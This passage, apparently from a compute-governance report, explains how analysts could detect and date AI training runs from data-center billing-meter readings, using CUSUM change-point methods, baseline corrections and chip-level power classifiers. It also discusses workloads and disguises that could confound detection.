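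| Event | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-second cycle, 30 MW swing | 0.025 MW | 0.008 MW | 0.004 MW |
| 30-second checkpoint pause, 225 MW drop | 22.5 MW | 7.5 MW | 3.75 MW |
| 5-minute partial stop, 75 MW drop | 75 MW | 25 MW | 12.5 MW |
| 10-minute full stop, 225 MW drop | 225 MW | 150 MW | 75 MW |
| Lasting start or end, 200 MW change | 200 MW | 200 MW | 200 MW |

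The iteration cycle is undetectable in 5-, 15- and 30-minute readings. If the site's other load varies by about 5 MW, a 30-second checkpoint pause would be clear in 5-minute readings, doubtful in 15-minute readings and invisible in 30-minute readings. Stops of 5 to 10 minutes would usually be visible at all three intervals, although 30-minute readings would make a complete shutdown look like a partial one. A lasting change in power appears at full size at all three intervals, and the interval length affects only how precisely an analyst can time it.

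## Finding the start, steady period and end of a run

A 60 MW training run at a site that normally draws 80 MW would raise the quarter-hour readings to about 140 MW for weeks, a change anyone could see on a graph. A 2 MW run would be much harder to spot, because the rest of the load varies by about that much. An analyst can handle both cases with the same five steps: remove the effects of weather and the calendar, estimate how much the load still varies, detect a shift in its level, check that the new level lasts, and detect the return to the earlier level.

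### Removing weather and calendar effects

Energy engineers have a similar problem when they measure how much electricity an efficiency upgrade saved. Other changes in the building, such as new servers, can hide or exaggerate the savings. Touzani, Ravache and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical change detection of building energy consumption*, developed a method for finding such changes in interval data.

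They first fit a baseline model, typically to a year of readings, which predicts the load from the time of the week and the outdoor temperature. For each later day, they reduce the difference between the predicted and actual readings to a single number. A change-point algorithm then divides the series of daily numbers into segments by minimizing

Σ C(segment) + βn

Here C measures how badly a constant mean and variance fit a segment, n is the number of change points, and β is the penalty for each one. The method finds many false changes when β is low and misses real ones when it is high.

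In tests on simulated data, the method detected 75–100% of the events, with false-positive rates of 20–70%. Touzani and colleagues meant it to help an engineer who would investigate each detection. An inspector checking compliance with a training limit would need to do the same.

At a data center, the temperature correction mainly accounts for cooling. Suppose the 80 MW site needs an extra 0.4 MW for every degree above 18 °C. On a 33 °C afternoon, cooling adds 6 MW, so the analyst corrects a reading of 86 MW to 80 MW.

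The analyst should fit the baseline model to readings from before the suspected run. If a run lasts from June to August and the analyst fits the model to that whole year, the model may attribute much of the 60 MW increase to hot weather. If a new campus lacks a full year of earlier readings, the analyst has to estimate the effect of summer from a few warm weeks or from similar sites.

The weather correction can also change once the run starts, because busier chips give off more heat. If cooling needs rise in proportion to the load, each degree adds 0.7 MW instead of 0.4 MW. The old correction would then leave 4.5 MW of weather effect in the readings on a 33 °C afternoon, so the analyst should refit it for the steady period.

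Weather is probably a bigger problem at small sites than at large ones. Computer Weekly's *Data dive*, an analysis of British data-center readings, links sharp peaks at small sites in July and August 2025 to heatwaves. Older air-conditioning units can draw two or three times their normal power when the temperature exceeds 30 °C. Large liquid-cooled sites are less vulnerable.

### Ordinary variation at real data centers

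The best public measurements are in *Data Centre Demand Profiles*, a dataset from UK Power Networks, which distributes electricity in London and the south-east and east of England. It contains half-hourly readings from about 100 operating data centers, starting in January 2023.

On weekdays, the average load at 96 of these sites varies by at most 5.8% over the day and is 3.9% lower overnight than at the midday peak, according to the website *The Cloud Kettle Index*. The Green Web Foundation's *What are datacentres doing to the UK's 2030 clean power goals?* also puts the daily swing below 10%.

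At an 80 MW site, a 5.8% swing is about 4.6 MW between the quietest and busiest times of day. A smooth daily cycle of that size has a standard deviation of 1.6 MW. The examples below use 2 MW to allow for some irregular variation. A single site could easily vary more, because the 5.8% comes from averaging 96 sites, which smooths out their individual changes.

UK Power Networks removes the sites' names from the dataset and identifies them only by voltage level and by whether the owner uses the site itself or rents space to other companies. The dataset has no labels for training, inference or any other workload. It also omits bad readings, so an analyst has to check for gaps before comparing one interval with the next.

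Each figure is the site's apparent power as a percentage of its maximum import capacity, so it can change even when real power stays the same. A site drawing 80 MW of real power and 26 Mvar of reactive power has an apparent power of 84 MVA. Cancelling the reactive power with capacitors would lower the reading by about 5%, the size of the normal daily swing. Raising the site's import capacity from 100 to 160 MVA would lower the percentage by more than a third.

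The percentages are also hard to convert into megawatts. According to the Green Web Foundation, the sites use around 25% of their connection capacity, partly because some have a spare connection. A site that needs 20 MW may have two 20 MW connections and appear in the data with 40 MW of capacity.

British readings may not be a good guide to other places. *Powering the Future of AI* (2026) compares half-hourly profiles from 87 British data centers with profiles from hyperscale sites (very large data centers run by cloud companies) in Texas. The Texas profiles have larger daily and seasonal swings, and their load factors are as low as 52%, compared with at least 67% in Britain.

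*Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) estimates hourly power for a fleet known to run AI, using 185 days of Alibaba's records for 155,410 GPUs. The power had to be estimated because the records contain no meter readings. The fleet and its supporting equipment averaged about 56 MW. Power varied by 6.1% within a typical day, but the average profile by hour of the day varied by only 3.0%, so correcting for the time of day would leave much of the variation within a day.

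The Alibaba fleet's power was also 39% higher in the last week than in the first, and the increase came in steps as capacity grew. An analyst who searched only for rises could mistake each step for the start of a training run.

Variation in power grows more slowly than the load. Across Alibaba's clusters, Li estimated that fluctuations in GPU power grew in proportion to average power with an exponent of 0.66 (90% range 0.55 to 0.99). If the same relationship held from an 80 MW site to a 1,000 MW campus, a standard deviation of 2 MW would become about 11 MW, with a range of 8 to 24 MW. A 100 MW run would be obvious at such a campus, but a 16 MW run like Llama 3.1-405B's could be less than one standard deviation.

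The analyst should calculate the standard deviation for a particular site from several weeks of adjusted readings before the suspected run. Outages and false spikes can inflate it, but an estimate based on the readings' median distance from their median is less sensitive to them.

### The cumulative-sum rule

A small but lasting rise may never produce an unusual individual reading. It does make most readings slightly higher than before, and the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, adds up these small differences until they are large enough to report:

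yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / σ

C⁺ᵢ = max(0, C⁺ᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

C⁻ᵢ = max(0, C⁻ᵢ₋₁ − yᵢ − k)

The symbols have these meanings:

- xᵢ is the demand in interval i, after the weather and calendar corrections;
- μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of demand before the suspected run;
- yᵢ is the distance of the reading from the mean, in standard deviations;
- C⁺ᵢ and C⁻ᵢ are the running sums for rises and falls, which both start at zero;
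- k is the allowance, which keeps small random differences from building up and is usually half the shift the analyst wants to find;
- h is the threshold, and the rule raises an alarm when either sum exceeds it.

If the mean is 80 MW, the standard deviation is 2 MW and the allowance is 0.5 standard deviations, a reading of 83 MW adds 1 to the upper sum. Five such readings in a row raise the sum from zero to a threshold of 5, and a sixth exceeds it. A reading of 80 MW subtracts 0.5, but the sum can't fall below zero.

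The 2 MW run from the start of this section is hard to detect because it raises the load by only one standard deviation. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of readings before an alarm for an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5. The next table converts these averages to time for 15-minute readings and compares them with a simpler rule that raises an alarm when one reading is more than three standard deviations from the mean.

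| Shift in standard deviations | CUSUM | Single-reading rule |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 intervals, or 4.8 days | 370 intervals, or 3.9 days |
| 0.5 | 38 intervals, or 9.5 hours | 155 intervals, or 39 hours |
| 1 | 10.4 intervals, or 2.6 hours | 44 intervals, or 11 hours |
| 2 | 4.0 intervals, or 1 hour | 6.3 intervals, or 1.6 hours |
| 3 | 2.6 intervals, or 39 minutes | 2.0 intervals, or 30 minutes |
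| 5 | 1.7 intervals, or 25 minutes | 1.0 interval, or 15 minutes |

CUSUM detects the 2 MW run after 2.6 hours on average, which is fast for a run that lasts weeks. But it also raises one false alarm every 4.8 days, or about 19 over a 90-day record in which nothing has changed.

By a standard approximation, raising the threshold from 5 to 8 would cut false alarms to about one every 100 days, while increasing the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift only from 2.6 to about 4 hours. An inspector reconstructing a run months later has no reason to prefer the lower threshold for its faster detection.

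The analyst can correct for the delay by looking back from the alarm to estimate the start date. One simple way is to find when the running sum last stood at zero, but this can give the wrong date. In the textbook's example, the mean rises at the eighth reading and the alarm comes at the twelfth. The sum has been above zero since the second reading, so this method would date the rise six readings too early.

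Fitting a step to the readings on both sides of the alarm works better. The analyst tries every possible time for the step and chooses the one that minimizes the sum of squared distances between the readings and the average for their side of the step. For a shift of one standard deviation, a standard large-sample result gives a 95% range of about 11 intervals either way, or nearly three hours with 15-minute readings.

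### Correlated readings

Those error rates assume that each reading varies independently of the one before, which is rarely true of real loads. An hour of heavy use, a warm afternoon or a large computing job can keep several consecutive readings high, and CUSUM will add them up as if a lasting shift had occurred. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) found that correlation can substantially change how long such rules take to raise an alarm.

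In a simple model of correlation, each reading's distance from the mean is a fraction ρ of the previous reading's distance, plus a new random amount. If ρ is 0.6, the total of many readings has about twice the standard deviation it would have if they were independent. A threshold chosen for independent readings will therefore produce false alarms far more often than once every 4.8 days.

Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, describe the usual remedy, which is to remove the predictable part of each reading and apply the rule to what is left:

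eᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) − ρ(xᵢ₋₁ − μ)

These residuals are independent if the model is right. The false-alarm rate then returns to one every 465 intervals, but small runs become harder to find. When a 2 MW run starts, the first residual is 2 MW higher than before, but later ones are only 0.8 MW higher because the correction subtracts most of the new level as carryover from the previous reading. The residuals have a standard deviation of 1.6 MW, so the lasting shift is half a standard deviation, and the average detection delay grows from 2.6 hours to a little under 9.5 hours. The uncertainty in a fitted start time also grows, from about 3 hours either way to about 11.

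An analyst can also choose the threshold without assuming a particular form of correlation. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) uses the block bootstrap, which builds artificial records by joining randomly chosen blocks of real consecutive readings. The readings within each block keep their correlation. The analyst runs CUSUM on many such records and adjusts the threshold until false alarms are as rare as required.

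The bootstrap needs a period without the kind of change the analyst is looking for, and a campus that runs one large training job after another may have no such period. The blocks must also be long enough to include slow variation, since blocks of a few hours would break up a week-long warm spell.

### Testing whether the new level lasts

Requiring the new level to last for a minimum time removes most of the remaining false alarms. After each alarm, the analyst could wait a week and check whether the average of the 672 quarter-hour readings is at least 1 MW above the old mean. If individual readings have a standard deviation of 2 MW and ρ is 0.6, the weekly average has a standard deviation of only about 0.15 MW. The check would therefore easily confirm a real 2 MW rise and almost never accept a chance series of high readings.

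The wait delays confirmation but doesn't change the estimated start date. It does little to rule out changes that last longer than a week, such as a new building or a warm spell that was poorly corrected for.

Combining evidence over time also reduced false alarms in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations of much faster meters. At a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period, their detector would wrongly flag about three periods a day. When they combined the evidence from successive periods, the detector raised a false alarm on only three of 2,000 simulated days without a dominant training run.

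A minimum duration can also exclude runs that a treaty would cover. The Llama 3.1-405B cluster, for example, could have passed 10²⁴ FLOP in just over two days, so a one-week rule would miss a run of that size. With a two-day rule, the average of the 192 readings would have a standard deviation of about 0.3 MW, which is still low enough to confirm a 2 MW rise, though less decisively.

Once the rise has passed this test, the analyst can check how steady the new level is. One reasonable rule is that on at least 90% of days, the median reading should be within 5% of the median for the whole period. For a load of 140 MW, that means daily medians between 133 and 147 MW. Medians keep short interruptions, which can affect many individual readings, from making a steady run look unsteady.

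The rule shouldn't require a perfectly flat load. Kimpson and colleagues cite Meta's report that temperature changed training speed by 1–2% over a day, and the power used by other equipment at the site also varies. Comparing the first and last weeks would reveal a gradual drift that stayed inside the 5% band.

Load factor is a less reliable test of steadiness. In synthetic profiles used by *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026), it is 98.7% for a training site, 92.3% for an inference site and 95.4% for a mixed one. These differences are small enough for one high reading to erase. If a site spends weeks at 140 MW but reaches 150 MW in a single interval, its load factor is about 93%, close to the inference site's.

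### Dating an abrupt start

The 60 MW run increases the load by 30 standard deviations, so CUSUM would usually raise an alarm in the interval when the load changed. The remaining task is to find the minute of the change within that interval.

Suppose the readings are 80 MW up to 10:00, 100 MW for 10:00 to 10:15, and 140 MW afterwards. If the load jumped once, the calculation used earlier for the rise at 10:06 shows how long it spent at the higher level before 10:15:

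15 × (100 − 80) / (140 − 80) = 5 minutes

The run therefore started at 10:10, give or take about a minute. Part of this uncertainty comes from ordinary variation in the rest of the site's load. An extra 2 MW during that interval, for example, would make the estimate 30 seconds too early. In general, the timing error is the interval length times the error in the reading, divided by the size of the jump. The meter's clock may also be wrong by 45 seconds.

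The calculation works only if the jump is abrupt, and one reading is not enough to confirm that. These three starts all produce a 15-minute reading of 100 MW but differ in 5-minute data.

| What the load did | 10:00–10:05 | 10:05–10:10 | 10:10–10:15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumped to 140 MW at 10:10 | 80 MW | 80 MW | 140 MW |
| Climbed evenly to 140 MW from 10:05 to 10:15 | 80 MW | 95 MW | 125 MW |
| Jumped to 110 MW at 10:05 and 140 MW at 10:15 | 80 MW | 110 MW | 110 MW |

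The load could have risen to 100 MW at 10:00, stayed there for the whole interval and jumped to 140 MW at 10:15. Based on the 15-minute record, the rise could therefore have begun at any time from 10:00 to 10:10, or later if the load briefly exceeded 140 MW. A slower ramp would produce several intermediate readings, from which the analyst could estimate when it began and ended.

### Staged starts and gradual endings

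Suppose a run reaches full size in stages, with the load rising from 80 to 100 MW on March 3, to 120 MW on March 7 and to 140 MW on March 12. Each step is ten standard deviations, so the analyst can date it to within a few minutes if it was abrupt. But the analyst can't tell from the meter data which step started the run, and the report should give all three dates because the earlier steps might have been tests or separate experiments.

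This nine-day ambiguity has little effect on an estimate of the run's total energy. The two earlier stages used 6,720 MWh above the old level, which adds only about 5% to the 129,600 MWh used by a 90-day run at an extra 60 MW.

To find the end of the run, the analyst applies the same rule with the steady level of 140 MW as the new mean and watches the lower sum. If the load falls abruptly from 140 to 80 MW and the interval containing the drop reads 120 MW, the drop came 5 minutes before that interval closed. The load should then stay low for a minimum period, perhaps two days, to distinguish the end of the run from a long interruption.

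After a run ends, the load may not return exactly to its old level. If other work at the site grew by 10 MW during the run, the load would fall to 90 MW instead of 80, so the analyst should look for a drop about as large as the original rise. At a site that grew as fast as the Alibaba fleet, a rule that required a return to 80 MW might never detect the end.

The end of a run is harder to date when the load falls gradually. Suppose the developer moves machines to other sites and the load falls by 1 MW an hour for 60 hours. Ignoring random variation, CUSUM would raise an alarm after about 3¼ hours, when the load would still be nearly 137 MW. The alarm dates the start of the decline fairly well, but the run could have ended at any point in the next two and a half days.

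Change-point algorithms that assume constant levels, including the one Touzani and colleagues used, tend to split a slow decline into several artificial steps. An analyst might interpret each step as a separate job ending. Plotting the readings would usually prevent that mistake.

Metered load may not drop when a run ends if new work takes over the machines immediately. Likewise, it may not rise when a run starts if training replaces other work at a site that is already full. Load can also drop before training is over, as with the smaller final stages in *EngGPT2*.

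The next table gives approximate uncertainties for 15-minute readings at the 80 MW site. They apply to ends as well as starts.

| Change in load | Uncertainty in the date |
|---|---|
| Abrupt 60 MW change | About 1 minute |
| 60 MW change of unknown shape within the example interval | 10 minutes |
| Lasting 2 MW change, independent readings | About 3 hours either way |
| Lasting 2 MW change, ρ of 0.6 | About 11 hours either way |
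| Decline of 1 MW an hour from 140 to 80 MW | About 2½ days |
| Three-stage start from March 3 to March 12 | 9 days |

All of these figures assume real meter readings, not estimates that the utility used to fill a gap.

### Attempts to date real runs

No published study appears to have dated real training runs from billing-meter intervals and checked the dates against a developer's logs. The accuracy figures above come from statistical theory and hypothetical loads, so the method's accuracy at an actual campus is unknown. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) reported that no published study had measured the false-positive rate of detecting training from power use.

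Researchers have since measured false alarms, but only with instruments that sample much faster than a billing meter. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current with a coil at the GPU. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which the operator switched between permitted inference and hidden training, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. We can infer little from these results about what a billing meter could detect, because it averages the current of an entire campus over minutes.

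Computer Weekly made the closest attempt to find training runs in billing-type data, using the half-hourly readings from UK Power Networks. It attributed peaks in late 2024 to the start of large training runs. It also described a high, jagged load from November 2025 to March 2026 as the signature of model training on Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, and linked it to a 16 MW cluster that opened in Surrey that November.

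The evidence for these dates is weak. Computer Weekly grouped the sites by voltage, and only 12 were in the highest-voltage group, so a change at one large site could move the group's line. The data are anonymous and don't confirm that the Surrey cluster was among the 12. Even if it was, installing and testing thousands of new GPUs would raise the load in November even without a training run.

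## Whether a steady load is training, and how much computing it represents

If a site's load rises by 100 MW, stays level for twelve weeks and then falls, the cause could be a training run or another kind of work. Some training runs also don't produce this pattern. An analyst therefore has to combine the meter data with evidence about who uses the site, which chips it holds and what the developer has said about the work.

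### Other loads that look like one long run

Inference for the public is usually the easiest alternative to recognize, because its load varies with user demand. In *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026) simulated inference power using records of 44 million requests to language models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The simulated load had a strong daily pattern and was higher and more variable on weekdays than at weekends. A training run's load doesn't depend on user demand and should not fall at weekends, so comparing weekday and weekend readings is a sensible first check.

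The daily pattern can disappear when a site is full. In the same simulations, large bursts of requests raised power less than proportionally at busy sites because few chips were free. If users' requests would need 110 MW of computing at the quietest hour and 150 MW at the busiest, a site with only 100 MW would draw close to 100 MW day and night.

Developers often use existing models to write training data for new ones, with no users waiting for the output. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an open language model family, used about 4.9 million processor-hours for this at the Frontier supercomputer. If 10,000 processors did that work at the reported 200 W each, they would draw a steady 2 MW for about 20 days, not counting cooling and other equipment. The work is inference, but its load would look like a short training run.

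A site that mixes workloads can look steadier than one that specializes. Majumder and colleagues simulated a shared site where inference had priority on the chips and queued jobs used whatever was left. Inference rose from midday into the evening while the queued work fell, so total power was flatter over the day than either part. A flat record therefore doesn't rule out a large amount of inference.

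In the same simulations, power at mixed sites still changed by relatively large amounts over 15 minutes, because queued jobs did not fully offset sudden changes in inference. An analyst could look for signs of mixed use by comparing a site's 15-minute changes with those expected from a single training run. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because the simulations left out cooling and batteries, and because failures and restarts also cause 15-minute changes during training.

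Running inference during pauses in training can also hide those pauses, even if the operator only wants a smoother load. *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (2026) proposes starting flexible inference jobs to fill the dip in power when a training cluster saves a checkpoint. A 5-minute record from such a site would contain fewer of the short dips that might otherwise suggest training.

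Much of an AI developer's own work is experiments that never become a finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated from financial disclosures that final runs made up 10–23% of spending on research computing at three AI companies. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues found that development work, including failed runs and tests of different settings, took 82% of the GPU-hours, not counting those used to generate training data.

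Ten 10 MW experiments running at once draw the same power as one 100 MW run. If each lasts a week and another immediately replaces it, twelve steady weeks contain 120 experiments, each using less than 1% of the total computing. A rule that applies to individual runs might not cover any of these experiments. Large runs separated by only minutes would also produce a single long steady period.

A newly opened data hall can also produce a large, lasting rise in load. Data centers open in stages over months or years, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes how the group studies them using satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI estimates that each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has a power of about 147 MW, so opening even part of one could look like the start of a major run. Satellite images can show roughly when construction finished, but a developer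 may start training as soon as the chips work. The hall would then open at the same time as the run began, and only a later fall in load would distinguish the run from the opening.

Cryptocurrency mines also run near full power day and night. Bitcoin miners use chips built for that one calculation, which cannot train a model, so an inspection or purchase records would distinguish a Bitcoin mine from a training site. Miners of some other currencies use GPUs, so finding GPUs would not rule out mining. A miner has a reason to switch off whenever electricity costs more than the coins it would earn, so repeated cuts at times of high prices would suggest mining. But some data centers also cut their load in return for payment.

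### How many jobs combine at one meter

Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues modeled how separate jobs add up to a site's load in *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (July 2026). They used the same 10 MW site with 2,840 servers that Vercellino and colleagues simulated. In the model, jobs arrive more often during working hours, wait in a single queue, and use between 1 and 256 servers each. Short jobs typically last about an hour and long ones about twelve hours.

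An idle server draws 420 W and a busy one averages 2,491 W, so each server that starts work adds about 2.07 kW. The power of the computing equipment is therefore

P = 1.2 MW + 2.07 kW × number of busy servers

The largest possible job uses 256 servers and adds 0.53 MW. Thirty-two jobs with eight servers each add the same amount. The meter measures only the total, so it cannot distinguish between the two cases.

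Ordinary variation at the site is much larger than either. With 60% of the servers occupied on average, the model's load has a standard deviation of 1.8 MW, more than three times the effect of the largest job. Most of that variation comes from changes in how many jobs are running, which the model combines with differences in job size:

Var(N) = E(J) × Var(B) + Var(J) × E(B)²

N is the number of busy servers, J is the number of jobs running, and B is the number of servers in a job. E means the average and Var means the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation.

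If the number of jobs averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, and each job uses an average of 8 servers with a standard deviation of 20, differences in job size contribute 200 × 400 = 80,000 to the variance in the total number of servers in use. Changes in the number of jobs contribute 10,000 × 64 = 640,000, or nearly 90% of the variance. The standard deviation of the total is about 850 servers, or 1.8 MW.

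The queue also hides the ends of jobs. At 80% occupancy, 76% of the model's jobs had to wait to start. When a large job finishes at such a site, waiting jobs can take its servers, and the load may hardly change.

A training run on 1,704 servers, or 60% of the site, would add about 3.5 MW to the load at an empty site but almost nothing at a full one, where it would displace other jobs. At the full site, the run might steady the load by leaving fewer servers for jobs that start and stop, but an analyst could easily attribute the steadier load to a longer queue of jobs.

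The model's average load almost exactly matches that of Vercellino and colleagues' simulation, but the two should agree because Chaudhary and colleagues took the power of a busy server from that simulation. The standard deviation is a better test, and the model's is about 8–9% too low at medium and high occupancy. Neither group had readings from a real site's meter. The job sizes are also more typical of a shared research cluster than of a campus where one developer uses most of the chips for months.

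### Training that does not look like one steady load

A 300 MW run divided equally among three campuses appears as a 100 MW rise in each campus's record. To find the run, an investigator has to know which campuses to compare and obtain data from each one's utility, and the interval lengths may differ. Someone who examined only one campus would see a third of the run's energy and might conclude that the run was below a threshold.

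Matching start and end times would help connect the three records, but would not be conclusive. Chaudhary and colleagues' model includes both jobs split across several sites, whose parts start together, and bursts of separate jobs that start at several sites within the same minute. Billing data could not distinguish the two.

Shared interruptions are better evidence, because a long failure at one campus can stop the others if they train synchronously. Suppose two campuses each have ten visible stops during the 8,640 quarter-hour intervals of a 90-day run. If the stops were unrelated, the expected number of matches, where both campuses stop in the same interval, would be 10 × 10 / 8,640, or about 0.01. Two or three matches would be hard to explain by chance, although a grid disturbance or a company-wide software update could also cause them.

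Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it combines training with text generation. The model generates many answers, a scoring system evaluates them, and the developer's software updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, describe three ways to divide this work among chips:

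- The same chips alternate between generating answers and training.
- Separate groups of chips generate and train, and each group waits while the other works.
- Both groups work at the same time, and the training group uses answers generated earlier.

The billing meter adds up the power of both groups. If the same chips alternate between the two phases within a few minutes, its readings average the phases.

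Text generation accounted for 87% of the energy used in the final training stages of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, according to Morrison and colleagues. Chips that generated text drew about 600 W each, while those that updated the model averaged 130–220 W because they spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for answers. Morrison and colleagues describe the generation as functionally identical to large-scale inference, but no users were involved, so its electricity use would not have followed users' daily pattern.

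Moving to this kind of training can therefore look like a partial shutdown. Going by Olmo 3's energy figures, each GPU drew about 650 W during pre-training of the 32-billion-parameter model, so 10,000 GPUs would draw 6.5 MW. If half of them then generated text at 600 W while the other half updated the model at an average of 175 W, the total would fall to about 3.9 MW. An analyst might conclude that training ended on the day of the drop, even though every GPU was still assigned to the project.

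Software settings can also change the load. Sharma and colleagues lowered the chips' clock speeds during reinforcement learning, which cut GPU energy per unit of training by up to 28% and slowed training by less than 2% in that test. A meter would show a lasting drop in power even though training continued at almost the same pace.

### Checking a declaration and discovering an unknown run

Training is easiest to identify at a site that serves one developer who has declared a schedule. A useful declaration would give the type and number of chips, the start and end dates, the expected power, any planned breaks and the other work at the site. The investigator can then calculate the expected meter readings and compare them with the actual ones.

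Suppose a developer declares a training run on 60,000 newly switched-on H100s from March 3 to June 1. At 1.68 kW per chip, including supporting equipment and cooling, the load should rise by about 100 MW on March 3 and fall by a similar amount on June 1. If the meter data match this pattern, the declaration becomes more credible. The chips could still have trained a different model or done other work that drew the same power.

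A mismatch is often more informative than a match. If the load stays 100 MW higher for a month after the declared end of the training run, the developer should be able to say what the chips were doing. If the load rises by 140 MW instead of 100 MW, the extra 40 MW is enough for about 24,000 more H100s. The explanation may be innocent, such as a new hall or less efficient cooling, but the investigator knows which dates and how much power to ask about.

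Even the first condition, a site with one known user, can be hard to establish. Epoch AI notes that AI companies' agreements to rent computing capacity are often secret. The *Google Omaha* entry in its data center directory lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as speculative. Users can also change. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX now rents some of its computing capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google.

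Without a declaration, an investigator has to search many sites for a run of unknown size and dates, and false alarms become a serious problem. For example, a test might flag 99% of sites with hidden training and 3% of the others. If ten of 1,000 data centers were hiding a run, the test would flag those ten and about 30 innocent sites, so three-quarters of the resulting investigations would find nothing. At a single site with a declared schedule, the same test would rarely raise a false alarm, and the investigator could check any false alarm directly.

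Kimpson's experiment with a current sensor on a GPU shows how a declaration could be checked with much finer data than a billing meter records. Kimpson recorded only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, whereas the usual approach is to give a classifier examples of both permitted and forbidden work. Kimpson's method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways.

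The result depended on the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left out idle GPU periods, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of the idle time, an error that an inspector would notice immediately. Letting training samples into the recordings was more dangerous. Adding 18 of them to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss every sample from one training run hidden alongside inference. The monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work and still recognized ordinary training, so testing it with a known training job would not have revealed the problem.

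An analyst with billing data faces a similar risk if the site was already training AI models during the baseline weeks. The safest baseline is a period when inspectors can verify what the site was doing, such as the weeks before the chips arrived or a supervised test.

### Accuracy figures from measurements at the chip

Two studies report much better results than anyone has shown with billing data. Both measured individual chips or small groups of them.

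In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that GPUs report about themselves, collected from 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, with up to eight GPUs per run. Their classifier distinguished training from other workloads, including cryptocurrency mining, with 98.2% accuracy. It recognized 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other runs, close to the rates in the example of 1,000 data centers.

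| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari | Billing meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Current to one GPU | Nine quantities on each GPU | Energy used by the whole site |
| Readings in 15 minutes | 9 billion | 900 of each quantity | 1 to 3 |
| Length of sample | 5 seconds | 5 or 30 seconds | 5 to 15 minutes per reading |
| Accuracy at recognizing training | 97% | 98.2% | No published figure |

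Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier and a billing meter use different parts of the electrical signal. The classifier recognized training mainly by the optimizer update, the short step in which the chip changes the model's parameters. This step makes the GPU's power dip briefly and gives the current a distinctive pattern, which a billing meter's 15-minute average removes completely. The classifier could not have used average power, because its probe does not respond to changes slower than 34 cycles a second.

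Rahman and Tajdari took readings only once a second, but they measured eight quantities besides power: processor activity, memory activity, memory in use, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction. A billing meter records none of these eight. The second stage of the classifier also relied on how the readings changed over time, not on their average levels. A 15-minute energy total covers thirty of the 30-second samples and shows none of the changes within them.

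A site's meter also records the combined power of thousands of chips that may be doing different work. A classifier trained on one GPU's power cannot be applied to that total, even if the readings are frequent enough. Kimpson and colleagues designed a separate method for whole-site power, but it needs at least two readings a second.

Deliberate disguise reduced accuracy in both chip-level studies. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier did worst when inference was mixed with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training that changes only a small set of added parameters. Detection fell to 48–88%, but rose to at least 98% when they added a rule specifically for detecting the optimizer update. Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy was 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads. A developer trying to disguise training in billing-meter data would not need such elaborate methods, since any other work that draws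 the same average power produces the same reading.

### Converting megawatt-hours into operations

If an analyst has good reason to think that a load was training, its energy can give a rough estimate of the computing:

operations = energy / (power per chip × facility overhead) × operations per second per chip

Power per chip includes the chip's share of the servers and network. Facility overhead is the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE). Energy has to be in joules and power in watts, so that dividing energy by power gives chip-seconds.

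A load of 100 MW for 30 days uses 72,000 MWh. For H100s, a reasonable starting point is 1.4 kW per chip, an overhead of 1.2 and 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Each chip then accounts for 1.68 kW at the delivery point, so 100 MW supplies about 59,500 chips. Thirty days is 2.59 million seconds, which gives

59,500 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.59 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations

Metered energy is a better starting point for estimating computing than the site's capacity. According to Epoch AI, average consumption at large AI data centers is typically 60–80% of capacity, so assuming full capacity would overstate the computing by 25–67%.

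The estimate still depends heavily on the power assumed for each chip. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, use an average of 7.3 kW for a server with eight H100s during training, or about 0.91 kW per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for equipment outside the servers. With a facility overhead of 1.2, the total is 1.25 kW per chip, and the estimate rises to 8 × 10²⁵ operations. The rule of thumb of 10 MW per 10,000 H100s, or 1 kW per chip, would raise it to about 10²⁶.

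The assumed speed may be too high for a whole run. Meta's H100s each averaged about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second over the Llama 3.1-405B run. At that speed and 1.68 kW per chip, 72,000 MWh would power slightly less than 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

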